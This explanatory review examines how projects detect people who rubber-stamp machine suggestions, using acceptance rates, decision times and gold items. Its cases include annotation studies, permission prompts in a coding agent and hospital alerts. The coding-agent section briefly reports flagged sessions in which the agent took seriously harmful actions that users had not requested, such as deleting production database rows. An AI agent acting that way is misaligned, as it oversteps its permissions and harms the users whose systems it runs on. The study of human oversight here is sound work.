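The researchers used the same method on text. The table compares the combined labels of three people working at their own pace with those of five fast workers (two for the news articles). Precision is the share of selected items that belonged to the category, and recall is the share of the category's items that workers selected.

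| Task | Seconds per item, own pace | Seconds per item, fast | Precision, own pace and fast | Recall, own pace and fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images of a given thing | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.97 and 0.97 | 0.96 and 0.81 |
| Positive tweets | 4.25 | 0.25 | 0.93 and 0.94 | 0.97 and 0.84 |
| Synonyms | 6.23 | 0.6 | 0.89 and 0.88 | 0.94 and 0.86 |
| Articles on a given topic | 14.33 | 2 | 0.96 and 0.95 | 0.94 and 0.81 |

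The fast labels were about as precise but missed more items. For images, ten fast workers were enough to bring recall back to 0.96, still in a fifth of the usual working time.

The articles are the best comparison for text annotation. They averaged 105 words, so a person reading at 240 words a minute would need 26 seconds to read one. Workers who set their own pace took 14 seconds per article, and their combined labels were very good. A threshold based on reading every word would have flagged the average worker, even though recognizing an article's topic evidently doesn't require reading all of it.

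Still, these results only partly justify accepting suggestions in two seconds. The method relies on workers making largely independent errors, but annotators who rubber-stamp the same suggestions share the model's errors, and modeling their reaction times can't recover judgments they never made.

The method also did poorly when workers had to notice that something was missing, which requires searching the whole image rather than glancing at it. When Krishna and colleagues asked people to press the key for images without a dog, recall at 100 milliseconds was 0.31, compared with 0.94 for finding dogs. It reached 0.90 only when they slowed the stream to 500 milliseconds.

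Reviewing an accurate model's suggestions is often closer to this harder task, because most suggestions are right and the annotator has to notice the few that are wrong. An annotator who glances at a customer message may confirm that it mentions a bill, but can't rule out that the main complaint is an outage described further down.

### Checking a suggestion takes less time

Careful review of machine suggestions is often faster than blind labeling, so a time threshold taken from an earlier blind round may be too high. Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, had two annotators check a language model's yes-or-no judgments about the emotions and tone of 40 Polish text fragments. When the researchers removed the model's labels, annotation took about 50 percent longer and agreement fell only slightly. The study is weak evidence about accuracy because it had only two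 annotators and no independent correct answers.

*Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence. Four annotators marked the grammatical structure of Czech sentences, sometimes by correcting a parser's output and sometimes from scratch. Working from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long on average, but accuracy was about the same. With no other aids, annotators got 95.0 percent of the labeled links between words right when correcting the parser's output and 94.5 percent when working from scratch.

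These ratios are large enough to make a threshold useless. If blind labeling takes a median of 18 seconds, careful checking might take a median of 12 seconds by the Polish study's ratio, or 10.6 by the Czech study's. A rule that flags reviews more than 30 percent shorter than the blind median has a cutoff of 12.6 seconds, so it would flag more than half of the careful reviews.

The time saved also varied greatly between the Czech annotators. The table shows how many minutes each took for 1,250 words when they also had automatic checks and a second annotation to consult.

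| Annotator | Correcting suggestions | Starting from nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 150 |
| 2 | 200 | 245 |
| 3 | 50 | 160 |
| 4 | 180 | 155 |

The median time for correcting suggestions is 130 minutes, so the 50 percent rule would flag only annotator 3, who took 50 minutes. This person was not unusually fast when starting from nothing, so general quickness doesn't explain the short time. They may have been efficient at correcting the parser's output or too ready to accept it. Accuracy averaged over the annotators was high with and without suggestions, but only checking annotator 3's own errors could show which explanation is right.

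### Faults in the recorded times

The software can record a time that has little to do with how long the annotator spent on the item. Most of these timing faults can hide fast decisions as well as make slower ones look fast.

- **Idle tabs.** On-focus time leaves out breaks spent in another window, but not those when the annotator walks away from the desk with the task window active. A two-second decision can then look like a ten-minute one.
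- **Batch submission.** If 20 items share one submit button, the log may contain only the time for the page. A total of 200 seconds could mean ten seconds on each item, or three minutes on one difficult item and about a second on each of the others. Some people also decide on all the items first and then submit them in a rapid burst, which makes careful decisions look instant.
- **Prefetched items.** Many tools load the next item in the background to avoid a delay. If the clock starts at loading, it includes time spent on the previous item. If the next item is already visible in a preview, the annotator may have read it before the clock starts.
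- **Server timestamps.** Zhang and Conrad measured the time between one submission and the next on the server. This includes the time the next page takes to load, so a slow connection makes a hasty person look more careful.
- **Extra steps after some answers.** The American election survey showed follow-up questions on the same page, depending on the first answer. People who didn't get one naturally finished sooner, so Greszki and colleagues calculated separate medians. On a review screen, rejecting a suggestion usually means choosing another label, so acceptances need their own median.

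Average decision times can hide rubber-stamping even when the log is correct. Suppose one annotator spends 12 seconds on every item, while another spends two seconds on half of the items and 22 on the other half. Both average 12 seconds, although the second annotator may be rubber-stamping half of the suggestions. Medians can also hide fast decisions. If someone makes 40 percent of their decisions in two seconds and the rest in 14, the median is 14 seconds. Project teams should therefore plot the full distribution for each annotator and report the share of very fast decisions.

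### Comparing times within items and within people

It is better to compare the time an annotator spends on each decision with the time they would normally need for that item than to use a fixed cutoff. No single number of seconds can allow for differences in items, screens and people.

The project estimates an annotator's expected time by taking the median time others needed to accept the suggestion on the same item and multiplying it by how long the annotator usually takes relative to others. Suppose the median is 12 seconds and two annotators each accept in five. One usually takes 60 percent as long as others, so their expected time is 7.2 seconds and they took about 70 percent of it. The other usually takes 20 percent longer than others, so their expected time is 14.4 seconds and they took only about 35 percent of it. Five seconds is therefore much more unusual for the second annotator.

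If only one person sees each item, the project can use a group of similar items, matched on length, suggested label and whether the annotator accepted the suggestion. It should also calculate pace separately for each version of the screen.

One fast decision is weak evidence of rubber-stamping, even after these adjustments. With the spread assumed in the mixture example, a careful annotator would take less than a third of their expected time on about 1.4 percent of items, so an annotator who does so on 20 of 100 items needs a closer look. Each project has to estimate the spread from its own data, preferably from work it has already checked.

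The comparison has one serious gap. It misses people who stamp everything, because they are never fast by their own standard. To avoid this, the project can measure each person's pace on blind items and adjust for the time suggestions normally save. It can also check whether an annotator's time increases with text length. A person who reads should usually take longer over 120 words than over 20, while someone who stamps may take two seconds over both.

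Decision times that stay flat as texts get longer are stronger evidence of rubber-stamping for varied free text than for standard forms, where careful people may need to read only the first line. If the times are flat, the project should examine the fast decisions, starting with those where the suggestion is known to have been wrong.

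## Gold items and the combination of signals

A project can use high acceptance rates and short times to decide whose work to examine. To confirm rubber-stamping, it needs suggestions it knows are wrong. An ordinary batch contains few of these, so projects mix in gold items.

### Why the suggestion has to be wrong

Suppose a gold message belongs under "outage". If the suggested label is "outage", people who accept it pass whether or not they have read the message. If the suggested label is "billing", a person who accepts it without reading the message fails.

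Gold items drawn at random from the queue mostly come with right suggestions. If the model is right 90 percent of the time, five random gold items have a 59 percent chance of including no wrong suggestions. It would take about 50 random items to get five wrong suggestions. Projects can get wrong suggestions with less effort by reusing model errors found in an audit, or by attaching a wrong suggestion to an item with a known answer. Real errors are better if there are enough of them, because invented ones may be easier to spot.

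Some gold items still need correct suggestions, or a person who rejects everything would get a perfect score. In *Swift Linked Data Miner* (2017), crowd workers judged logical statements that a program had derived from data. The correct answer was yes for some test questions and no for others, so nobody could pass by always choosing the same one.

### Choosing, mixing in and scoring gold items

The known answers should come from experts who labeled the items blind. *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021) provides a checklist of what researchers should report, including how they selected their gold items, how often the items appeared, and what threshold they used to exclude workers. When annotators review suggestions, the project should also record how many of the gold suggestions were wrong.

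Published frequencies for gold questions vary widely. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, describe two rules from earlier work. One inserts a gold question for every four questions. The other, developed for estimation tasks such as guessing prices, sets the number of gold questions at the square root of the number of labels a person provides, so 400 labels call for 20. In *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), 14 annotators labeled about 200,000 Bangla comments without machine suggestions, and 2 percent of the items were gold. At that rate, an annotator sees five gold items in every 250. If only a tenth of the gold items had wrong suggestions, an annotator would have to label 2,500 items to see five of them.

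Gold items should look like the rest of the work and appear at random points. Workers who share information can learn to recognize a small gold set, as Checco, Bates and Demartini found in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*. The project should also leave gold items out of the acceptance rate. Adding five wrong suggestions to 100 ordinary ones from a model that is 90 percent accurate lowers the batch's accuracy to 86 percent, which also lowers a careful annotator's acceptance rate.

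In a test for rubber-stamping, an annotator fails a gold item by accepting its wrong suggestion. An annotator who rejects the suggestion but picks another wrong label has made a mistake, but has not rubber-stamped. The share of wrong gold suggestions that an annotator accepts is an estimate of *u*, and the share of right ones they accept is an estimate of *s*.

### Three failures out of five

Suppose a project shows each annotator five gold items with wrong suggestions and flags anyone who accepts three or more. If the annotator accepts each one independently with probability *u*, the chance of a flag is

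10*u*³(1 − *u*)² + 5*u*⁴(1 − *u*) + *u*⁵

| Annotator | *u* | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, very easy gold items | 0.05 | 0.1 percent |
| Careful, moderately easy gold items | 0.20 | 6 percent |
| Careful, hard gold items | 0.40 | 32 percent |
| Stamps half the items, misses 20 percent of errors in the rest | 0.60 | 68 percent |
| Stamps nearly everything | 0.90 | 99 percent |

The rule is good at separating people who rubber-stamp nearly everything from careful people, as long as the gold items are fairly easy, but it misses about a third of those who rubber-stamp half their work. A longer test reduces false flags. With ten items and a threshold of six failures, the rule flags 0.6 percent of careful annotators who miss 20 percent of errors, and still catches 99.8 percent of those who accept 90 percent of them.

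Some projects are much stricter. *Beyond Labels* (2026), which measured how long people take to select and rank words, included five sentiment questions with obvious answers and excluded anyone who missed even one. If careful people slip on 2 percent of these questions, the rule excludes about 10 percent of them. If the test items were instead errors that careful people miss 20 percent of the time, the rule would exclude 67 percent of careful people. Excluding people for one mistake is therefore defensible only when the items are ones that almost nobody gets wrong by accident.

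### Hard items and wrong answer keys

An annotator may fail a hard gold item because they lack the knowledge it requires. At the rates in Beck and colleagues' experiment, the three-of-five rule would flag 4 percent of annotators if the gold items contained altered digits, and 82 percent if they contained errors that can be spotted only by someone who understands the annotation rules.

Like comparing error types, testing annotators without suggestions can help separate ignorance from rubber-stamping. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which sets out conditions for effective human review of machine decisions, proposes regularly measuring how many planted faults a reviewer catches unaided. An annotator who labels gold items correctly without suggestions, but accepts wrong suggestions on similar items, has the necessary knowledge. They may have found the suggestions persuasive, or they may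 not have checked them. An annotator who also fails the items without suggestions probably needs training.

The answer key can also be wrong. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 high-school students look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without a deliberately imperfect classifier. When the researchers scored the assisted decisions against the labels in a public repository, 15.6 percent were over-reliance, meaning the student agreed with a wrong prediction. A panel of one radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the same images and judged 23 of the 50 indeterminate. The measured rate of over-reliance fell to 11.4 percent when the researchers left those images out, and to 7.8 percent when they also scored the remaining images by the panel's grades.

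On three images, the panel agreed with the classifier rather than the repository, so 101 decisions that had counted as over-reliance became correct. On two other images, 51 decisions changed in the opposite direction. The new grades may also be wrong, because before discussing the cases, the three readers agreed only slightly better than chance on the full grading scale (0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement).

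One bad gold item can do a lot of harm in a short test. Suppose one of the five "wrong" suggestions is right, and a careful annotator accepts it. The annotator then needs only two more failures to be flagged, and at *u* = 0.20 the chance of being flagged rises from 6 to 18 percent. Projects should therefore use only items on which several experts agreed without seeing one another's answers.

### How many flagged annotators are rubber-stamping

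Even a fairly accurate rule produces many false flags when rubber-stamping is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 annotators rubber-stamp, and a rule based on acceptance rates and times catches 80 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the careful annotators. It flags 40 rubber-stampers and 47 or 48 of the 950 careful annotators, so only about 46 percent of the flags are correct.

Now suppose the project gives the flagged annotators the five-item test and keeps the flag only on those who fail. Nearly all of the 40 rubber-stampers fail, as do about three of the 47 or 48 careful annotators if errors on the two tests are independent. About 93.5 percent of the remaining flags are then correct.

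| Share of annotators who rubber-stamp | Correct flags, log rule only | Correct flags, log rule and gold test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 14 percent | 73 percent |
| 5 percent | 46 percent | 93.5 percent |
| 20 percent | 80 percent | 99 percent |

Used alone on all 1,000 annotators, the gold test would catch almost all of the 50 rubber-stampers, but it would also flag about 55 careful people, so only 47 percent of its flags would be correct. Requiring both signals raises that percentage.

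The drawback is that the ten rubber-stampers the log rule missed never take the gold test. A project can estimate how many rubber-stampers the rule misses by also testing a random sample of the annotators it did not flag.

### When both tests fail for the same reason

The 93.5 percent figure is too high if something other than rubber-stamping makes both tests more likely to flag a person. A difficult queue can do this, because careful annotators miss more wrong suggestions there. Their acceptance rates then rise further above the queue's accuracy, and they fail more gold items drawn from the same queue.

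Suppose 190 of the 950 careful annotators work in a difficult queue, where they miss 35 percent of the wrong gold suggestions, while the other 760 miss 12 percent. The table uses invented flag rates for the log rule and calculated rates for the gold test.

| Careful annotators | Flagged by the log rule | Flagged by the gold test | People flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 in the difficult queue | 17 percent | 23.5 percent | 7.6 |
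| 760 in other queues | 2 percent | 1.4 percent | 0.2 |
| All 950 | 5 percent | 5.8 percent | 7.8 |

Each test has the same overall false-flag rate as before, but together they now flag about eight careful annotators instead of three. The share of flags that are correct falls to about 84 percent, and nearly all the false flags are in the difficult queue. Comparing annotators only with others in their queue would remove much of this problem.

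Difficulty could cause both high acceptance rates and gold failures, but it is less likely to cause short times. In *PhyGround*, annotators spent longest on the videos they disagreed about most, so difficulty seems to slow people down. Gold failures are therefore stronger evidence of rubber-stamping when combined with short times than with a high acceptance rate. But a tight quota could make even careful people rush and make mistakes.

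Signals can also overlap because they measure nearly the same thing. The researchers behind *PhyGround* combined four:

- scores that hardly varied across all of an annotator's work
- identical scores on every question about the same video
- large disagreements with other annotators
- a short time on the page, or no record of playing any video

The researchers aimed to remove annotators only when several signals were abnormal, and kept 352 of 459. They describe the signals as independent, but anyone who gives the same score throughout must also give identical scores within each video, so two abnormal signals may be only one piece of evidence.

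The 107 removed annotators rated differently from the rest. Removing them changed the video models' scores by an average of 0.059 points on a five-point scale, about twice as much as removing a similar share at random. However, removing careful annotators with unusual standards could have a similar effect.

### From a flag to a decision

A project can use these tests in stages. It can first screen everyone by acceptance rates and times, because these are already in the log. In the example, this leaves about 88 people for the gold test.

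*Help Me Write a Story* (2025), a study of feedback on fiction by language models, used a similar screen. After every batch, the researchers calculated each annotator's agreement with others, median time and variation in time. They then manually graded the work of annotators with unusual figures. Other annotators redid about 360 responses.

*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) excluded two participants solely because they had not marked any of the machine's relevance scores as incorrect. Marking none as incorrect is good evidence of carelessness only if those participants saw several scores that were clearly wrong.

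Suspiciously fast times can have innocent explanations. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared 60 pairs of stories, each about 450 words long. One person took a median of 108 seconds per pair, although reading both stories at 240 words a minute would take about 225 seconds. The researchers kept this person's work after finding that the annotator was an English major and professional reader who had worked at a steady pace. Removing the work would also have changed the results by only 2 to 4 percentage points, about as much as removing that of some slower annotators.

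The person's background plausibly explains the speed. The other two reasons are weaker, because someone clicking at random can also keep a steady pace, and one careless vote in seven may not change the overall result much. A few gold items would have given more direct evidence.

The second stage is to confirm the suspicion with gold items or blind relabeling. In blind relabeling, another person labels a sample of the accepted items without seeing the suggestions. This needs no gold items but takes far more labels. Suppose the labels are yes or no, and the model and the second person are each wrong 10 percent of the time, independently. The second person will disagree with about 18 percent of the labels from someone who accepts everything, and with about 12 percent of those accepted by a careful annotator who misses a fifth of the model's errors. With 100 items, each figure typically varies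 by three or four points by chance, so a reliable comparison takes about 300 items.

Another option is to temporarily hide the machine's suggestions from a flagged annotator until they have answered. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators saw the model's output only after making their own judgment, and an expert later reviewed a set of items chosen for disagreement. The model had correctly identified several examples that people had missed, so disagreeing with it does not show that an annotator was right.

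Someone should then read the failed items, because the answer key may be wrong, the failures may all involve the same misunderstood rule, or the screen may have cut off the relevant text. They should also check the on-focus time for those items, since a reviewer who spent 40 seconds on each probably tried to judge them.

Inspecting ordinary work is also useful, but an overall error rate can hide rubber-stamping. For *MultiWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark in which people judged videos, the researchers inspected 20 percent of every batch. If more than 10 percent of the inspected annotations were wrong, a different annotator relabeled the whole batch. Under the same rule, an annotator who accepted every suggestion from a 93 percent accurate model would have an error rate of about 7 percent and usually pass. Inspectors therefore need to check separately how the annotator handled wrong suggestions.

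The last stage before any penalty is to speak to the annotator. This can reveal causes that the log doesn't record, such as an unreasonable quota or an instruction to trust the model. Several recent projects document such contact, mostly as part of routine quality control:

- For *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025), researchers met annotators individually to review their work, and planned to ask for poor annotations to be redone.
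- *MENLO* (2025), which collected quality ratings in 47 languages, held weekly sessions with annotators from an outside company and kept a log of difficult questions.
- For *FLUID* (2026), a study of AI guidance for practical tasks, reviewers resolved errors with the annotator responsible. This was probably easier than usual because the three annotators were also authors of the paper.

In *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?*, annotators who fell below the required score on gold items had to stop work, retrain on the kinds of cases they had found difficult, and qualify again. The researchers also reviewed the affected batches and had them redone where necessary. This is a sensible response to a first confirmed failure because it repairs the data whether the cause was carelessness or confusion. Hettiachchi and colleagues describe an earlier study in which workers were warned about low accuracy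 and told to reread the instructions before being blocked.

A project should also tell users of the dataset how much checking took place. For each kind of label, *FLUID* states whether a model proposed it and whether people reviewed all of it, audited a sample or left it unreviewed.

### Gold items for preference data

Preference data often have no true labels, as *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out, so most pairs of responses cannot serve as gold items. The exceptions are pairs on which nearly all readers agree.

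Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, explain why with a simple model. An annotator judges a pair properly with probability θ and otherwise picks at random. If a share *q* of careful people prefer response A, this annotator picks A with probability

θ*q* + (1 − θ)/2

If careful people are evenly split, *q* is 1/2 and the whole expression equals 1/2 for any value of θ, so the answer gives no information about effort.

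A careless annotator on a review screen accepts the suggestion instead of choosing at random, so the project should suggest response B on pairs where almost everyone prefers A. If 95 percent of careful annotators prefer A on each pair and the suggestion doesn't sway them, the three-of-five rule flags 0.1 percent of careful annotators. If only 60 percent prefer A, it flags 32 percent, most of whom just have different tastes.

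To find suitable pairs, Liu and colleagues use a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a response. They select the pairs whose predicted preference is furthest from 50 percent. In most of the six datasets they examined, the predictions matched the human choice for over 90 percent of the pairs in the most certain tenth. Because some mismatches remain, they suggest that experts check the selection.

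The researchers then ran an experiment with 90 annotators to compare these gold items with explicit instructions such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who answered all the gold items correctly were more accurate on the other pairs than those who missed at least one. This gap was larger for the realistic gold items than for the instructions. The experiment supports using realistic items, but it doesn't test how well they detect rubber-stamping because the annotators saw no machine suggestions.

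*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which collected preferences from people in five countries, used more obvious tests. One example asked for an essay for a school science project, and only one of the four responses was an essay. The others were about a cruise, a recipe and a joke. Reasonable people will agree on the answer to such an item, but someone who reads only the first line of each response can pass it.

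These tests made up 9.4 percent of the tasks in training, and the project removed annotators who failed two or more. It also held back each group of 500 annotators until the group had passed at least 85 percent of its tests. Each annotator had to complete ten training tasks, so they would have seen about one test on average. The group threshold could therefore reveal a widespread problem, but the training tests alone gave little information about individuals.

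During the main collection, the project also required annotators to give written reasons for 28 percent of their choices, and auditors rated the reasons for quality. It removed people who repeatedly gave poor reasons, copied and pasted them, or seemed to have used AI to write them. The project mainly tried to improve quality through guidance, but still removed more than 350 annotators who failed several checks. A written reason is useful because the annotator can refer to details of the responses, although a language model can do the same.

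Researchers can choose gold items for other subjective tasks by using items on which earlier annotators agreed. For their main set of excerpts, Schroeder and colleagues chose four test questions on which 13 or 14 of 15 people had agreed, so between 7 and 13 percent had disagreed with the expected answer to each. The experiment's failure rate of 11.6 percent is within this range, so ordinary differences of opinion could explain all of it.

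Repeated items, unlike gold items, don't require an agreed answer. *Telepresence Video Quality Assessment* (2022) used both for ratings of video calls. Each session included five videos with reliable scores from a pilot study and later repeated five videos that the person had already rated. *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a dataset of judgments about the beauty of images, flagged people whose repeated ratings differed unusually widely or who gave nearly the same rating throughout, and excluded 16 of 145 annotators.

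Repeating an item with the same machine suggestion can make rubber-stamping look like consistency, because someone who accepts the suggestion both times gives the same answer. The project can avoid this by suggesting response A the first time and response B the second. A person who accepts both has contradicted themselves. A careful person might also do this if the responses are about equally good, so the test should use pairs on which people seldom change their minds when they label without seeing a suggestion.

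## Logs from deployed systems: coding agents, hospital alerts and insurance claims

Many people approve or dismiss machine output in jobs unrelated to producing data. Logs of their decisions can cover millions of cases, but these jobs differ from annotation in what the machine proposes and which response takes the least effort.

| Work | What the machine proposes | Easiest response | What an unchecked response can cause |
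|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation | a label | accept | a wrong label in the data |
| Using a coding agent | a command to run on the user's computer | approve | deleted files or leaked data |
| Prescribing and ward care | a warning about a patient | dismiss | harm to the patient |
| Reviewing insurance claims | a refusal to pay | sign | an unpaid bill that the plan should have covered |

Annotators are paid to review, but someone using a coding agent, a program that writes and runs code on request, is trying to finish their own task, and every request for approval interrupts it. Unlike annotators, they risk damage to their own files if they approve a bad command, which gives them an extra reason to check. Hospital alerts also interrupt doctors, who often have information about the patient that the software lacks. Doctors who review insurance claims are the most like annotators, because reviewing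 is their job and other people bear the consequences of their mistakes.

### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97 percent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The agent can also present a plan for approval, and users reject 39 percent of these plans. Anthropic acknowledges that most commands are probably safe and routine, but takes the 97 percent approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex.

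The approval rate alone is little evidence of rubber-stamping. Calculating the minimum number of wrongly approved commands requires knowing what share of commands deserved approval, which nobody has measured. If 95 percent did, users approved at least 40 percent of the commands they should have rejected. If 99 percent did, the approval rate is below that share and gives no evidence that users approved any commands they should have rejected.

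Dangerous commands may also be too rare to affect the approval rate much. Suppose one in every 1,000 commands is dangerous. A user who rejects only that command has an approval rate of 99.9 percent, and a user who approves everything has a rate of 100 percent. At an approval rate of 97 percent, users reject 30 of the 1,000 commands, and at least 29 of those are harmless. People may reject a harmless command because they have changed their minds or want the agent to try something else. The approval rate then depends mostly on how often users want a different approach, and hardly at all on whether they notice danger.

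Users rejected some plans, so they don't agree to everything the agent proposes. But the difference in rejection rates doesn't show that they check commands less carefully than plans, because plans may need changing more often. Two programmers can reasonably want different plans for the same task, and rejecting a plan is a natural way to ask for changes. Perfectly careful users would produce the reported figures if 39 percent of plans and 3 percent of commands were unsuitable.

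The 97 percent also leaves out commands that ran without a prompt. In June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allowed some shell commands automatically. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Because the people least interested in reviewing commands see fewer prompts, the figure probably understates how readily users as a whole let commands run.

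### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic also reported a test that used a suggestion known to be wrong. An outside research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused.

The wrong-acceptance rate *u* was therefore 86.4 percent, with a sampling error of only about two points either way because there were so many testers. If these testers approved harmless commands as often as ordinary users approve prompts, *s* was about 97 percent, only about 11 points higher than *u*, and the testers as a group were close to rubber-stamping.

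The test can't show which testers were careless, because each saw only one dangerous command. The result would be the same if one tester in seven checked every prompt, or if every tester checked about one prompt in seven. Some testers who approved the command may have read it without understanding what it would do.

Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Lack of knowledge doesn't easily explain the drop, because a person who can recognize a destructive command at the start should still be able to recognize it an hour later. The drop suggests that some testers had stopped reading. It is unlikely to be due to chance, since if the true refusal rate were still 17 percent, a group of only 60 testers would have about a one in 200 chance of refusing 5 percent or fewer.

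Differences between testers could account for some of the drop. Unless the vendor randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, people who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts before seeing it. About 83 percent of testers approved the command even early in a session, so fatigue can explain only a small part of the overall result, and shorter sessions would not have prevented most of the approvals.

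It's unclear whether the artificial setting made testers more or less careful. None of their own code was at risk in the environment built for the study, so approving a destructive command was less reckless than it would be at work. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and this may have made them more attentive than usual.

Data from Anthropic suggest that manual approval sometimes fails outside the laboratory. The company examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that allowed it to analyze their data. Of the flagged sessions where users approved actions manually, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database. The flagged sessions were not a random sample and a model graded the harm, so the figure doesn't give the rate for ordinary sessions.

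Anthropic published these results while announcing that an automated check would replace most permission prompts by default. It had an interest in them, because poor human performance supports that decision. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post on the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of confirming actions but asks for more independent confirmation of the company's security claims. The tester study is still much better evidence than the 97 percent figure, because it measures what people do when approving is wrong.

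### Alerts that doctors dismiss in seconds

In hospitals, the habitual response to an alert is to dismiss it. Medical record software warns doctors about possible problems such as drug interactions, and a doctor who stops reading the warnings closes them all. If each alert counts as a suggestion to reconsider something, this doctor accepts no suggestions, right or wrong, so *s* and *u* are both zero. An audit that checked only for high acceptance rates would misclassify this doctor as an unusually critical reviewer. For alerts, the warning sign is a high dismissal rate, but this is also ambiguous because many alerts deserve dismissal.

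Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, studied one alert on a hospital campus in Singapore. It appeared when a physician opened the record of a patient whose urinary catheter had been in place for a long time, which raises the risk of infection. The physician could order the catheter's removal, give a reason for keeping it, or click "dismiss". A dismissed alert came back the next time a physician opened the record.

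The log covered 66,049 alerts shown to 1,152 physicians over about 20 months. They dismissed 91.2 percent of them. The researchers used very short response times as signs of habit:

| Response | Share of all alerts |
|---|---|
| Dismissed in under 1 second | 13 percent |
| Dismissed in under 2 seconds | 57 percent |
| Dismissed in under 3 seconds | 72.5 percent |
| Dismissed at any speed | 91.2 percent |

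The researchers thought it unlikely that anyone had assessed the alert's content in under a second. Raising the cutoff from one second to two more than quadruples the number of dismissals that appear habitual, so the count depends heavily on the choice of threshold.

Physicians also got faster with practice. The average response took 5.90 seconds at a physician's first alert and 2.43 seconds at the 60th. The guideline quoted in the alert has 18 words, which take about 4.5 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. Physicians may therefore have read the guideline before most of their first responses, but later responses were usually too fast for that. The guideline never changed, though, so a physician who had seen it 59 times didn't need to reread it but still needed to think about the patient.

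To measure habit, Wang and colleagues gave each physician a habit strength *H*, which started at zero and changed after every alert:

*H*(new) = *H*(old) + α × (response − *H*(old))

The response is 1 for a dismissal and 0 for anything else, and α sets how fast the habit forms. With α = 0.1, the first dismissal raises *H* to 0.10, the second to 0.19, and the tenth in a row to 0.65. If the physician then acts on an alert, *H* falls to 0.59. *H* is a running average of past responses that gives recent ones more weight.

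The researchers tried three values of α between 0.01 and 0.1. When a physician's habit strength was one standard deviation higher, the odds of dismissing the next alert were 64 to 81 percent higher, and the odds of dismissing it in under a second were 36 to 51 percent higher. They compared each physician with themselves at other times and adjusted for factors such as the patient's condition and the number of earlier alerts. The pattern held from interns to senior specialists.

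The results are consistent with habit, but as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the study can't show that habit caused the dismissals. The measure of habit strength is based only on past dismissals, so it also rises when a physician has a good reason to keep dismissing the alert. If a patient needs a catheter for several weeks, the right decision is the same every day. On average, a physician saw the alert about eight times for the same patient, so many of the fast dismissals may repeat a decision the physician had already considered.

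The design of the alert probably also encouraged dismissal. Recording a reason would have stopped the alert from coming back, but took more effort at that moment than dismissing it with a click. The crowd workers who checked emissions tables also tended to choose the easier option when rejecting a figure meant typing in a new one.

Differences between physicians accounted for about 72 percent of the unexplained variation in whether they dismissed an alert, but only 16 percent of the variation in how long they took. A physician's tendency to dismiss alerts was therefore much more stable than their response speed, so a single fast response is weak evidence about the individual who gave it.

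### Overrides judged case by case

The Singapore study lacks information on whether the catheters should have been removed. Other researchers have used patients' records to judge whether doctors were right to override an alert, which means continuing without making the suggested change.

Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, analyzed 4.4 million alerts from two Saudi hospitals. Doctors overrode 95.2 percent of them. Two pharmacists examined 307 of the overrides, first separately and then together, and judged 79.5 percent appropriate. Their agreement in a pilot round was fairly good, at 0.71 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

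The results varied greatly with the type of alert:

| Alert type | Share overridden | Overrides examined | Share judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose outside the usual range | 97.8 percent | 36 | 89 percent |
| Duplicate drug | 94.7 percent | 37 | 86 percent |
| Drug interaction | 97.3 percent | 37 | 84 percent |
| Drug allergy | 91.3 percent | 37 | 62 percent |
| New drug allergy | 49.3 percent | 37 | 43 percent |

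Doctors overrode only half of the alerts about new drug allergies, so as a group they weren't dismissing every alert. They may still have dismissed other types out of habit. For example, a doctor can recognize a duplicate-drug alert at a glance and close it without checking which drug is duplicated.

The sample contained similar numbers of each common type, although duplicate-drug alerts made up 80 percent of the total. Weighting each type by how often doctors overrode it raises the share of appropriate overrides from 79.5 to about 87 percent. However, in the pilot they used to develop their criteria, the pharmacists had judged that only 59 percent of 92 alerts were appropriately overridden. The share seems to depend considerably on the sample and the criteria.

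Other studies also vary widely in the share of overrides they find appropriate. Alsaidan and colleagues cite an American inpatient study in which reviewers judged 60 percent of overrides appropriate. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that American clinicians dismissed 57.6 million alerts about harmful drug effects in 2014, roughly 90 percent of them appropriately and about 5.5 million inappropriately.

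These figures are good evidence that unnecessary alerts partly explain a high override rate, but much weaker evidence that the doctors were paying attention. If 87 percent of alerts deserve dismissal, a doctor who closes every alert unread will make an appropriate decision 87 percent of the time. Detecting habitual dismissal requires looking at the alerts that deserved a response, just as testing annotators with gold items requires items with wrong suggestions.

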